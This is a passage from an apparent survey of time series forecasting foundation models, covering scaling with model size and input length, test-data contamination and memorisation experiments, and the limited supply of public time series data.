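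*Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (Pichler, Podest and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check by testing two sizes of Toto 2.0 and two of Chronos-2 on ten tasks with very long series, five of which involve electricity prices. The table converts the scores into error as a share of the seasonal naive forecast's error, using a measure for probabilistic forecasts.

| Input length | Toto 2.0, 22 million | Toto 2.0, 2.5 billion | Gain | Chronos-2, 28 million | Chronos-2, 120 million | Gain |
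|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.671 | 0.643 | 4.2% | 0.572 | 0.564 | 1.4% |
| about 2,000 | 0.637 | 0.620 | 2.7% | 0.547 | 0.524 | 4.2% |
| about 4,000 | 0.631 | 0.608 | 3.6% | 0.543 | 0.522 | 3.9% |
| about 8,000 | 0.675 | 0.622 | 7.9% | 0.548 | 0.528 | 3.6% |

In Chronos-2, the gain from a larger model triples as the input grows from 512 to 2,000 values, then stays about the same. In Toto 2.0, the gain does not grow until the input reaches 8,000 values, twice the length on which Datadog trained these models. It doubles there because the small model's forecasts worsen more than the large model's, which are also slightly worse than at 4,000 values. Ten tasks are too few to rule out an interaction between model size and input length, but they suggest that it differs between model families.

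### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't include training data or computation, so a developer cannot use it to decide whether to use a budget for more parameters or more data. In some families, such as Toto 2.0, the larger models are also trained on more data.

Models from different families differ in developer, year of release and training recipe as well as size. Dai and colleagues therefore measured the effect of size only within four families, which contain 12 of the 21 models. But they chose β to match both these measurements and the change in each model's error as its input grew, so differences between families can still influence β. Those differences also affect the errors that the formula has to predict, and can easily outweigh the effect of size. On the ten tasks of Pichler and colleagues, for example, the small Chronos-2 model had an error 11% lower than the largest Toto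 2.0 model when both received about 4,000 values, though it has about one ninetieth of the parameters.

The point where longer inputs stop helping is also less certain than the formula suggests. Only nine of the 21 models accept 8,192 values, and only 12 of the 23 tasks have that much history before every forecast. On eight models and 12 tasks with full coverage, increasing the input from 1,024 to 2,048 values lowered the error by 3.5%, and a further increase to 4,096 lowered it by another 1.3%. Beyond that, the error rose slightly. A curve that levels off without rising was off by an average of 11.90% on the left-out datasets, almost as accurate as the published formula.

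Part of this limit may come from the input lengths used in training. None of the nine models that Pichler and colleagues tested became more accurate on average with inputs longer than those it was trained on, and most became less accurate. TimesFM-2.5, which Google trained on inputs of up to 16,256 values, improved slightly until its inputs reached about 16,000 values. However, *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models* reports that when models of about 255 million parameters were trained separately at input lengths of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096, the second doubling still helped less than the first. The diminishing gains therefore do not come only from using models beyond their training length.

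### When the average input length misleads

How much history is useful depends on how often the data are recorded. Meyer and colleagues shortened the input of their model t0 on 12 combinations of dataset and forecast horizon. With only 64 past values, the error rose by 42% on hourly data but by 3.7% on daily or slower data, because 64 days contain nine weekly cycles, while 64 hours contain fewer than three daily ones. For COVID-19 deaths, the model's forecasts were 22% better with the last 64 days than with all 182, which included the very different early months of the pandemic.

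Rare events can make a much longer history valuable. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) describes a test on minute-by-minute data in which the previous outage is the best guide to the effect of the next one. The histories are up to 2,048,000 minutes long, or almost four years. The released models in this test use at most the last 2,048 to 32,768 values. When the previous outage was further back than that, they forecast less accurately than the same models with the limit removed.

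### Inferring the rule of a series

A longer history might help because distant values directly affect the future. Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, give another reason, which applies even when only the latest values have a direct effect. A model that forecasts many series first has to identify what kind of series it has been given, and a longer history helps it do that.

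Suppose a series follows one of two equally likely rules. Under the first, each value is 0.3 times the previous one, plus noise. Under the second, the multiplier is −0.3. The values have a variance of 1 under both. If the latest value is 2, the best forecast is 0.6 under the first rule and −0.6 under the second. The latest value alone doesn't reveal which rule applies, so the best forecast based only on that value is 0. Always forecasting 0 gives an average squared error of 1.00, compared with 0.91 when the rule is known. Earlier values remove this disadvantage by showing whether consecutive values tend to have the same sign.

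In general, the squared error of the best possible forecast from the last W values is

error(W) = variance of the noise + average variance of the forecast across the rules that could have produced those values

The forecast weights each possible rule by its probability given the input. Butera and colleagues prove that if the next value depends on the last P values, the input length W must exceed P to reach the minimum error, assuming that P values are not enough to identify the rule. *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* (2026) points out that this requirement is much too weak for seasonal series. In a weekly pattern where every hour has a different value, the latest value alone determines the next one, so P is 1. But a model given only three days of the pattern cannot predict the other four, so a longer input keeps helping until it covers nearly the whole week.

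Butera and colleagues tested their explanation on Moirai 2 and another foundation model, Timer-XL. They gave each model the latest 24 hours of a series, preceded by a stretch of the same series that had ended two weeks earlier. On most of the four datasets, lengthening this older stretch improved the forecasts much as lengthening an unbroken input did. The older values had probably lost most of their direct influence on the next day, but they still showed how the series behaves. A gap of exactly two weeks keeps daily and weekly cycles aligned, so the test does not show how well the models would forecast with an arbitrary gap.

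A simulation removes that complication. The team generated 1,000 series, each with its own rule for computing the next value from the last two. A small network trained on one series came close to the minimum error using just two values, but a single network shared by all the series needed many more. When the team also gave the shared network 46 earlier values from the same series, it again needed only two recent values.

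A model trained on more varied data has more possible rules to eliminate. In another simulation, networks trained on several kinds of process did worse than networks trained on one kind at a given input length, but caught up when the input was longer. The result was similar on real data, where Moirai 2 and Timer-XL needed much longer inputs to match small PatchTST models trained on other series from the same dataset.

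### Why size and history might work together

Identifying the rule also takes a more flexible model than applying it. In one experiment by Butera and colleagues, every series followed a linear rule based on its last two values. A linear model shared by all the series had an error well above the minimum even with 300 past values, while separate linear models fitted to 300 values of each series came close to the minimum. The shared model has to use the past values both to judge which rule is likely and to apply that rule. This requires multiplying past values together, which a linear model cannot do because it only computes a weighted sum of them.

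Dai and colleagues offer a theory of why extra capacity should be worth more with a longer history. They describe a rule as a list of coefficients and assume that a more capable model can estimate more of them. Being able to estimate one more coefficient lowers the variance of the forecast error by

a × b × L / (1 + b × L)

where a is the variance that this coefficient contributes and b is how quickly history reveals it. With b = 0.001, the model removes a third of a from 500 values and 80% from 4,000. The theory explains both why the benefit of size grows with the input and why it levels off. It does not say how many parameters a network needs for each extra coefficient.

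### Learning from the same history in training

Models trained on a single dataset can learn the rule during training, so a fair comparison should give them the same history as the foundation models. Dai and colleagues trained DLinear and PatchTST on the last 1,024 to 8,192 values before the first forecast. They gave nine foundation models inputs of the same length and kept those models' weights frozen. When forecasting, DLinear and PatchTST read only the latest 96 values.

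With the shortest training record, R at a horizon of 96 was 1.042 for DLinear and 0.885 for PatchTST. With the longest, R fell to 0.931 and 0.833, respectively. The average foundation model did better at every history length and horizon, but its lead over PatchTST shrank as the history grew.

A second experiment showed that an input of 96 values put the single-dataset models at a disadvantage. The team varied the input length independently of the training record's length and also trained TimesFM 2.5 further on each task. The table gives R at a horizon of 96, averaged over training records of 4,096 and 8,192 values.

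| Model | Input of 96 values | Input of 512 values |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 1.041 | 0.886 |
| PatchTST | 0.914 | 0.858 |
| TimesFM 2.5, frozen | 1.043 | 0.804 |
| TimesFM 2.5, trained further | 0.826 | 0.749 |

The frozen foundation model was worse than both PatchTST and the seasonal naive forecast with 96 input values, but it beat both single-dataset models with 512. Further training cut its penalty for the short input from 0.240 to 0.077, which suggests that what a model has learned about a series can partly replace a long input. The size of the reduction is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.017 to 0.325.

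### How well models use the history they get

To measure how much of the available information a model uses, Dai and colleagues generated series with two opposite rules, like those in the example above. The last 96 values were the same under both rules, so only earlier values could show which one applied. They measured each forecast's error against the true expected value, then divided it by the error from repeating the last value. Lengthening the history from 96 to 2,048 values lowered this ratio from 0.324 to 0.127 for TimesFM 2.5. On series where each value depends on the one eight steps earlier, the ratio for Chronos-2 fell only from 0.344 to 0.264.

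The team also examined where TimesFM 2.5 holds this information. They recorded how its activations changed when they gave it 512 values of a series instead of 96, and averaged this change over four series with the same rule. Adding the average change to the activations for a new 96-value series lowered the error by 7.5%. Adding a change taken from series with the opposite rule raised the error. The same operation did not improve Chronos-2's forecasts.

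A statistical calculation that was given the rule's type and strength, and had to infer only its sign, reached a ratio below 0.001 from 512 values, even when the rule was half as strong. The models had a harder task because they were not given the type of rule. But their inputs contained enough information to identify the sign almost perfectly, so in this case the remaining error came mainly from how they used the history, not its length.

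## Could gains from scale come from having seen the test data?

If a model was trained on a benchmark's test series, or on closely related ones, its score will overstate how well it forecasts new data. This problem, called contamination, matters for scaling because the gains from size are small. If ten times the parameters lower the error by about 3%, an advantage from contamination of a few per cent that grows with model size could account for the whole gain.

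### How test data gets into training

Model developers and benchmark designers take data from the same public archives. *Chronos* (2024), which introduced the model of that name, describes training on 28 datasets, 15 of which were also used for testing. Only the end of each series was held back. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues traced the data behind 22 foundation models and found that only 6% of the 401 datasets they identified had never been used to train any model. Yao and colleagues used Australian electricity demand both for training and as supposedly unseen data. Lag-Llama and Timer were also trained on it, and Chronos and TimesFM were tested on it zero-shot.

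Such overlaps are easy to miss because archives rename, rescale and resample each other's data. One set of electricity readings is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third. The Chronos training data include solar power from every American state at intervals of five minutes and one hour, and GIFT-Eval tests models on the Alabama data at four intervals, some of which are the same.

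A model can also learn about a test series from a related one. If a snowstorm keeps customers away from two shops in the same city, a model trained on one shop's sales can learn about the drop in the other's. A model fitted to a single series is trained only on values from before the test period. But most benchmarks use past dates, and a foundation model's training data often run past the test period, so they can include related series that cover it.

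In a test described by Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, Rodrigo and Ortiz forecast metro ridership in Madrid with a model trained only on bus, road and train series. The average error was 43% lower when the training series continued through the test period than when they stopped before it.

Nearly all the training series in that test were closely related to the metro. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues therefore ran another test with a smaller share of related series. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices but not the American S&P 500, and had it forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. When the training data included the indices up to December 2020, the model's error during the coronavirus crash was about 12% lower than when they ended in December 2019, although the extra index values made up less than 1% of the training data. From May onwards the two versions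 did equally well. Stock markets rarely move together as closely as they did in that crash, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other series.

### How contamination could bend a scaling curve

Contamination can exaggerate the gains from scale, because larger networks have more room to store particular series. If it lowered every model's error by the same percentage, it would shift the scaling curve down without changing its slope. Suppose instead that a tenfold larger model truly lowers the error from 0.700 to 0.679, or 3%, and that contamination takes 1% off the small model's error and 4% off the large one's. The measured errors are then 0.693 and 0.652, so the apparent gain is 6% and the exponent doubles from 0.013 to 0.027. A model that has memorised a test series can also score below the irreducible error, because it reproduces noise that no forecaster could have predicted.

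Some of Moirai's gains from scale may have come from overlap between its training data and the test data. Aksu and colleagues pretrained new Moirai models on a corpus without the GIFT-Eval test datasets and compared them with the original models, whose training data included the earlier parts of some test series. The original models usually did better on those datasets, especially at long horizons. From these results, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues calculated that the overlap lowered the percentage error (MAPE) by an average of 4 points for the small model, 13 for the base model and 34 for the large one.

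The table behind these averages repeats several results under two different datasets, and in one case the large model without the overlap failed badly, with an error of 169%. The average errors below exclude both copies of the repeated results and the failed case, leaving seven combinations of dataset and horizon.

| Moirai model | With overlap | Without overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 103% | 108% |
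| Base | 90% | 106% |
| Large | 85% | 101% |
| Fall from small to large | 18% | 7% |

Size still helps without the overlap, but less than half as much. The two corpora differ in other ways, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference. Seven results on road traffic and taxi data are too few to show how much contamination distorts scaling curves in general.

### Rain gauges inside and outside the training data

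*How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) compares data that were in a released model's training files with similar data that were not. The Chronos corpus contains daily rainfall from some American weather stations but not from others in the same national network. The researchers took 576-day windows from both groups, all from 2010 to 2014, and had the models forecast the last 64 days of each window from the first 512. They matched 299 windows from stations in the corpus to the Chronos training files, day by day. The 300 comparison windows came from stations typically 39 km from the nearest station in the corpus.

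The usual error measures were useless here because about 73% of the days were dry. The models' median forecast was therefore nearly always zero, and MASE was identical for small and large models on at least 97% of windows. Yang and colleagues instead used the models' own training loss, summed over the forecast. For Chronos, this loss is the negative log-likelihood.

At all four model sizes, from 20 million to 709 million parameters, the loss was 3% to 4% higher on windows used in training than on other windows. It should have been lower if training on a window had helped. The loss was higher partly because more rain fell in the training windows, relative to the usual daily changes. After adjusting for this, it was still about 2% higher, but with a wide margin of error. The largest advantage from training that is consistent with the data is 4.8% to 5.2% of the loss, depending on the model,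 or up to 5.7% after accounting for nearby gauges recording the same storms.

Two versions of Moirai, two of TimesFM, and Lag-Llama served as controls, because their published training data do not list these stations. They also had a higher loss on the windows from the Chronos corpus, so those windows are harder to forecast. Compared with these models, Chronos had an advantage of about 1% on its own training data, which could easily be due to chance. By this method, the advantage could be at most 5.8%.

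A limit of 5% is not reassuring by itself, because a model with ten times the parameters may have only 3% less error, though the two figures use different measures. The study could reliably detect only an advantage of 11.5% or more. Comparing how much the loss falls with model size on each group of windows is more informative. Yang and colleagues also measured the loss on windows that began in June 2024 or later, after Amazon had built the Chronos models.

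| Parameters | In the training files | Other stations, same years | Other stations, from June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 141.4 | 136.9 | 126.7 |
| 46 million | 139.7 | 134.7 | 124.4 |
| 201 million | 133.3 | 128.7 | 119.1 |
| 709 million | 130.7 | 126.3 | 116.7 |
| Fall from smallest to largest | 7.6% | 7.7% | 7.9% |

The larger models improved as much on data for rain that fell after their training as on the rainfall data they were trained on. For this model family and this kind of data, the gain from size can't come from memorising test data.

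The last column also shows why comparing old and new data is a poor way to measure contamination. The models had trained on neither the recent windows nor the older ones from the same pool of stations, yet their loss was about 8% lower on the recent windows because the recent rainfall was easier to forecast.

### How much repetition memorisation takes

Yang and colleagues then planted between 1 and 32 copies of each selected window in a corpus of rainfall windows. They continued training six of the models on this corpus for ten passes, so each selected window appeared between 10 and 320 times in training. Some copies were exact, and others were near-duplicates, with a correlation of 0.99, or blends of the selected window with another one. The team looked for windows on which a model improved more than it did on 400 similar windows outside the training set. The table shows the fewest exposures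 at which they detected this larger improvement.

| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million | 20 | none | none |
| Chronos, 709 million | 20 | none | none |
| TimesFM 1.0, 200 million | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| TimesFM 2.0, 500 million | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Moirai small | none | none | none |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | none | 10, but not at higher doses |

Larger models memorised more readily. After 20 exposures, eight of ten exact copies were detectable in the large Chronos model and four of ten in the smaller one. When the team checked the large model after every pass, they detected memorisation from 8 exposures.

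Ordinary pretraining involves far less repetition. Yang and colleagues estimate that Chronos was trained on each day of these rainfall records about once in unmixed form and about six times in blends with other series. A whole test window almost never appeared in exactly the same position. This would explain why the planted data had a detectable effect and the original training data did not. The planted copies also made up 19% of the experiment's corpus and came last in training, which probably made them easier to memorise.

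Chronos may be a mild case, however. The published training schedules of TimesFM 1.0 and Moirai imply several passes over their data, and TimesFM also learned from near-duplicates and blends. Training a larger model and making more passes over the same public data would each increase the risk. The small Moirai model memorised nothing, but it also gained least from the overlap with GIFT-Eval. Yang and colleagues could not test the large model, which had seemed to gain most, because they could not train it stably.

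### Forecasting data from after the models' release

A model cannot have memorised values that did not exist when it was trained. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, used only test data from 1 January 2026 onwards. They report that all six pretrained models in the comparison came out before that date. They also tested four classical methods and three models trained on each dataset. The table shows the best MASE in each group.

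| Data | Pretrained | Classical | Trained on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.689 | 0.928 | 0.870 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.073 | 1.499 | 1.202 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.620 | 0.746 | 0.786 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.043 | 1.191 | 1.093 |
| Air quality, hourly | 0.895 | 1.024 | 0.903 |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 1.155 | 1.045 | 1.227 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.390 | 2.405 | 2.539 |

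Pretrained models won on five of the seven kinds of data, so contamination cannot explain all of their success on older benchmarks. But their lead over a small network trained on each dataset was under 1% for air quality and about 5% for weather.

The tests found no difference between any of the thirteen methods on daily exchange rates. The seasonal naive forecast had the best classical result, 2.405. With only 29 currencies, the study could have missed a small advantage for the pretrained models, but the best one's error was less than 1% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's.

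A classical method called Theta ranked first on electricity, though not by enough to rule out chance. Moghadasi and Ghaderi forecast every series from a single starting date, and forecast hourly data 48 hours ahead. The electricity result therefore comes from 46 series over the first two days of January, one of which was a public holiday.

The study also tests two sizes of Chronos-Bolt, a faster successor to Chronos. The larger model has about four times as many parameters. Its error was 1% to 4% lower on five of the seven kinds of data, but 1% higher on weekly page views and 7% higher on electricity. These results are consistent with the gain of about 2% that the formula of Dai and colleagues predicts for this difference in size, but also with no gain.

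Testing on new data does not remove every advantage of having trained on similar data. Wikipedia page views up to late 2023 make up most of the TimesFM training corpus, and pretrained models had their largest lead on page views. The TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places ahead of the Chronos models on Wikipedia data and only 0.09 places ahead on everything else. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that benchmarks should hold out whole domains as well as recent dates. But most of the lead on page views is not specific to TimesFM. On daily views, the best TimesFM model's error was 26% lower than that of the best classical method, and Chronos-2's was 21% lower. Pretraining is also meant to teach a model how a kind of series behaves, so this advantage is a problem only when someone takes a score on familiar domains as evidence about unfamiliar ones.

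### How TIME tries to keep its test data new

Waiting for new data is slow and leaves little history to test on. The post-release study had only eight months of monthly data. For *It's TIME*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead looked for existing data that other benchmarks had rarely or never used. They collected 50 datasets from government portals, research and industry partners, open repositories and forecasting competitions. These include ocean currents off Australia, car park occupancy in Singapore and American job openings. Each of the 98 tasks pairs a dataset with a forecast horizon that suits its use, such as four hours, one day or one week for car parks.

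The team also screened the data for quality. Software flagged series with many missing values, almost no variation or no detectable pattern over time, and people then decided what to remove. This makes the benchmark cleaner than the data many forecasters work with, and probably easier to predict.

Unfamiliar datasets make direct overlap unlikely, but they don't stop models from learning about the test period from related series. The ocean current records end in August 2024 and the Singapore weather records in January 2025, before the release of several of the models on the benchmark. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that even data from different periods can leak information. To keep the test period out of the training data, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues would require every test value to be later than the last training value of any model in the comparison.

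TIME will also offer less protection against contamination as it ages, because its data are public. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, point out that nothing prevents future developers from training on them, so the benchmark relies on developers to report it. Their own benchmark of 100 tasks also relies on such reporting. It lists overlap with the training data on 28 tasks for Moirai 2.0 and 10 for TimesFM-2.5, and replaces the affected scores with those of Chronos-Bolt. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) proposes a benchmark that updates automatically, so that each new model can be tested on data from after its training.

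### Which scaling results are at risk

Contamination should make large models look better, so it can't explain why larger versions of Moirai 2.0 did worse, or why the large networks of Qiu and colleagues failed to beat small ones. It is a more serious concern where larger models seemed to do better on old public datasets. Time-MoE is one example, and its average gain of about 4% is small enough that modest contamination could matter.

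Toto 2.0 provides the best evidence that size helps without contamination. Datadog trained the base models only on its own monitoring data and synthetic series, yet they improved with size on GIFT-Eval and, with one exception, on TIME. Khwaja and colleagues tuned their settings on GIFT-Eval's validation data, but only with a small model, which gives the large models no special advantage. Both benchmarks include some data from cloud computing, a field well covered in the models' training data, and two of TIME's authors disclose that they work for Datadog. Neither the overlap nor the affiliation explains why the larger models did better across a wide range of other data.

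Dai and colleagues' formula also predicted Toto 2.0's gains from size fairly well when they fitted it without that family. If contamination had produced much of the gain in the other models, Toto 2.0's curve should have been clearly flatter. Five models are too few to rule out a small effect, but the result makes it unlikely that the 3% gain per tenfold increase comes mainly from memorised test data.

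## How much time series data is there, and why is so little of it public?

Model developers and benchmark designers keep using the same archives partly because few others exist. The largest open collections contain a few hundred billion time points. Datadog trained its largest Toto 2.0 models on about two trillion points from its own computer systems, and released the models but not this data. Such totals are a poor guide to how much a model can learn, because they depend on how developers count and how often each sensor takes a reading.

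### From one billion points to trillions

The *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021), which began with 20 datasets, was the first comprehensive collection for training and testing one model on many related series. Woo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers*, estimated that the archive and the datasets in GluonTS, a forecasting library, together held about a billion observations. They considered this too little for a foundation model and assembled LOTSA, the Large-scale Open Time Series Archive, to train the first Moirai. Google was already using a larger private dataset. Sen and Zhou (2024), in *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting*, reported training the first TimesFM on 100 billion real-world points.

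More recent corpora often include synthetic series, which a program generates. *EIDOS* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) released a corpus of over 170 billion points. About 83 billion come from the Chronos training data, 23 billion from GIFT-Eval Pretrain, the training collection for the GIFT-Eval benchmark, and 64 billion are synthetic. *Kairos* (2025) introduced PreSTS, which mixes real and synthetic series. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) reports that TimeBench, the corpus behind Timer-S1, has over a trillion points. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) gives the same figure for Google's latest model.

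| Corpus | Year | Time points | Synthetic share | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monash archive | 2021 | under 1 billion | none | yes, for research |
| LOTSA | 2024 | 27.6 or 231 billion | none added | yes |
| Chronos corpus, main real part | 2024 | 83 billion | none in this count | yes |
| GIFT-Eval Pretrain | 2024 | 230 billion | none added | yes |
| Time-300B, used for Time-MoE | 2024 | 309 billion | 3% | yes |
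| PreSTS | 2025 | over 300 billion | some | no |
| EIDOS corpus | 2026 | 170 billion | 38% | yes |
| TimeBench | 2026 | over 1 trillion | some | not stated |
| RMISC | 2026 | 142 billion | none added | yes |
| TimesFM-3 corpus | 2026 | over 1 trillion | some | in part |
| Datadog's internal metrics | 2026 | 2.14 trillion | none | no |

Google has not published how much of TimesFM-3's training data is synthetic, but its list of sources allows a rough estimate. Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, the model's download page, lists GIFT-Eval Pretrain, Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, popular Google searches up to the end of 2022, and synthetic and augmented data. If the page views and searches have not grown much beyond the 100 billion points of the first TimesFM, the real data come to at most 330 billion points, so at least two-thirds of the trillion would be synthetic or augmented.

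The Datadog figure is 42.5% of the 5.04 trillion points that the larger Toto 2.0 models processed, so it may count some points more than once. *This Time is Different* (2025) reports that the first Toto model trained on 2.36 trillion points, of which 1.59 trillion were neither repeated nor synthetic.

### Why the totals mislead

The two figures for LOTSA describe the same archive. Woo and colleagues counted 27.6 billion observations, treating all the values a multivariate series records at one moment as one observation. Aksu and colleagues counted each variable separately and got 231 billion. Liu, Aksu and colleagues explain that the 230 billion observations in GIFT-Eval Pretrain, a subset of LOTSA, differ from the older figure of 27 billion only in how they were counted. Zhou and colleagues took 23 billion points from GIFT-Eval Pretrain, probably counting them as Woo and colleagues did.

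Counting readings doesn't measure information well, whether simultaneous readings are counted separately or as one. If a weather station records temperature, humidity and pressure every hour, the three readings are related, so together they add more information than one reading but less than three unrelated ones.

How points are counted matters most for weather and climate data, where one dataset can cover thousands of places. Shi, Wang and colleagues list 280 billion points from nature in Time-300B, which is 90% of the corpus. LOTSA has 4.2 billion in its climate and nature categories by the smaller count. Both corpora have about 16 billion points on energy. Almost all of the difference between LOTSA's 27.6 billion points and Time-300B's 309 billion therefore comes from measurements of the natural world, and much of it may be due to how the points were counted.

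How often a sensor takes a reading matters just as much. Recording a processor's temperature every ten seconds gives 3.15 million points a year, 5,256 times as many as the 600 in fifty years of monthly unemployment figures. Nearly half of Datadog's internal data for Toto 2.0 consists of readings taken every ten seconds. Khwaja and colleagues lowered that share from 78.5% in the first Toto to train the model on a greater variety of behaviour.

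The rows of the table also can't be added up, because the corpora overlap. GIFT-Eval Pretrain is part of LOTSA, and the EIDOS and TimesFM-3 corpora both draw on it. *Time Series as Language* (2026) merged GIFT-Eval Pretrain with the Chronos collection, but added only ten of that collection's 67 subsets to avoid duplicates and benchmark test data. Three of the ten are the same weather records at hourly, daily and weekly intervals, and two are collections of synthetic or blended series.

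Blending existing series can enlarge a corpus without new measurements. The method in *Chronos* rescales up to three randomly chosen real series and adds them together with random weights. Liu, Aksu and colleagues used a version of it to make 30 million series with 63 billion points, about a fifth of the 295 billion they used to train Moirai 2.0. Such blends can help a model, but they add no information about hospitals or shops beyond what the original series contain.

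Limiting the largest sources makes a corpus much smaller. Edwards and colleagues capped each dataset at roughly 15% of their collection and ended up with 8 billion data points. They attribute the larger size of other collections mostly to synthetic data and the lack of such caps. *Synthetic Series-Symbol Data Generation for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) examines four large corpora, including LOTSA and Time-300B, and finds that a few domains dominate each of them.

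### The comparison with text

Woo and colleagues contrasted the billion observations available before LOTSA with the trillions of tokens used to train language models. By simple count, Datadog's 2.14 trillion internal points now exceed the 1.4 trillion tokens on which Hoffmann and colleagues trained the language model Chinchilla in 2022. But Alibaba trained Qwen3, an open language model released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, more than 100 times the size of Time-300B. Developers of the leading closed models no longer publish their totals.

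A time point, however, is a much smaller unit than a token. Toto 2.0 turns each patch of 32 values into one vector, whereas a language model turns each token into one. The 5.04 trillion points therefore make 158 billion patches, about a ninth of the number of tokens in Chinchilla's training text and less than a two-hundredth of the number in Qwen3's. This conversion isn't exact either, because it depends on the model. EIDOS, for example, gives every value its own vector.

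*There is No "apple" in Timeseries* (2025) argues that collecting everything on the internet works for text and images but not for time series. People write about and photograph almost anything, including apples, so a large enough collection of either will cover most things people care about. A time series exists only where somebody decided to measure something repeatedly, so collecting more of what is already online mainly adds more weather, traffic and electricity data. The argument explains why volume alone is a weak remedy, but it doesn't show that the missing subjects behave in ways a model couldn't learn from the existing ones.

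### Data that companies keep to themselves

Businesses record sales, orders, machine readings and payments, and they have good reason not to publish them, since a competitor could use them to infer a retailer's margins or a factory's problems. The total amount of this data is unknown because its owners don't publish inventories, but the training data lists of recent models describe some of it. Besides Datadog's metrics, they include 1.48 billion daily observations from 2.15 million series that Salesforce recorded in its own cloud systems.

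Some companies do not even describe the private data they train on. Ant International trained *Pythia* (2026), a forecasting model unrelated to the language models of the same name, on public and internal data. The company labels the internal data "Industrial" and does not disclose the sources or any finer categories.

Companies also may not be free to train on the data they hold. Datadog monitors its customers' systems, but it trained both generations of Toto only on metrics from its own systems. Even its two trillion points are therefore only part of the data that passes through its servers.

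### Privacy and licences

Health records are the clearest example of data that privacy keeps from being public. LOTSA has 1.6 million healthcare observations in six datasets, or 0.006% of the archive. Time-300B has 471,040, fewer than a sensor recording every ten seconds produces in two months. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *RMISC* that healthcare and finance often place stricter limits on sharing because their data are sensitive or commercially valuable.

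Privacy is only part of the reason the healthcare total is so small. The healthcare series in Time-300B average only 269 values, so low sampling rates or short records also contribute. Researchers can collect much more data when they record volunteers directly. For example, a single experiment on controlling a computer game with brain signals supplies 574 million values to RMISC, the corpus that Sun and colleagues built. However, these signals were recorded every two milliseconds and are little help to a hospital that wants to forecast admissions.

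Household electricity readings are sensitive because they show when people are at home and when they sleep, so modellers often use data from simulated buildings instead. RMISC has 15.7 billion values of simulated demand from a collection called BuildingsBench, and only 40 million real values from the same collection. It also contains nearly 2 billion readings from British and Australian smart meters, so privacy has restricted this kind of data but hasn't made all of it unavailable.

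Licences can keep data out of a training corpus even when anyone can download it. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Monash Time Series Forecasting Repository*, which covers a later version with 30 datasets, states that all of them are for research purposes only. A university can train on them freely, but a company that wants to sell forecasts has to check whether it is allowed to. No corpus lists the datasets left out for this reason, so it is hard to estimate how much data licences exclude.

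### Public data that nobody has prepared

Government agencies publish thousands of time series, but tables on web pages have to be extracted before a model can train on them. *Time-MMD* (2024) collected data from nine sources, most of them government agencies, downloading files in bulk where possible and using custom programs to extract the rest from individual pages. It then discarded early years with too many gaps and changed the intervals of the security and climate series, partly because the agencies had published them irregularly.

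Large amounts of public financial data can go unused. Time-300B contains 413,696 finance points in total. RMISC, published less than two years later, includes one dataset of minute-by-minute Chinese share prices with 6.5 billion values, from the public platform Hugging Face. Market prices were never as scarce as their small share of Time-300B suggests. Companies' internal data, such as their orders and cash flows, remains private.

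This cause of scarcity is the easiest to remove, since removing it takes only labour. But the work tends to yield more of the types of data that agencies and exchanges already publish.

### Numbers without descriptions

A time series is less useful if nobody knows what it measures, in what unit, or how often. These details help developers find duplicates, group related variables and keep test data out of training, but they are often missing. Dozens of the datasets listed for RMISC have a mixed or unknown sampling interval.

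The loss is greater for models that read text along with numbers, because they need context, such as that a series shows weekly petrol prices in Italy and that the government changed a tax in March. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* built a new collection of series with written context instead of merging existing datasets. It covers 190 variables, ten in each of 19 domains. Keeping data confidential can also mean removing descriptions. Datadog removed identifying details from the metrics it used for the first Toto, leaving only the numbers.

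### Series with only one short history

Many of the forecasts that matter most to governments and businesses are of slow series, such as yearly harvests, quarterly output and monthly inflation. The next table compares LOTSA's observations at each interval with the output of one sensor that takes a reading every ten seconds.

| Interval | Observations in LOTSA | Time the sensor would need |
|---|---|---|
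| Yearly | 873,297 | 101 days |
| Quarterly | 2.3 million | 268 days |
| Monthly | 11.0 million | 3.5 years |
| Weekly | 18.5 million | 5.9 years |
| Daily | 709 million | 225 years |
| Hourly, or every few hours | 19.9 billion | 6,300 years |

Weekly and slower series together make up 0.12% of the archive. More funding and greater willingness to share data cannot raise this share much, because each country has only one economic history, and a monthly series grows by just twelve values a year. Adding more countries helps, but the same oil shocks and pandemics affect most of them, so a hundred national records contain much less information than a hundred independent ones would.

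Private data does not fix the shortage of slow series either. The corpus for *Pythia* includes Ant International's internal data, yet series recorded every five minutes still account for more than half of the available training windows. The developers compensated by drawing the rare slow series more often during training, which repeats the same histories without adding new ones.

### The shortage of series with covariates

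Few public datasets record covariates, such as promotions or the weather, together with the series to be forecast, over the same period and with correct labels. A model needs such datasets to learn how to use covariates.

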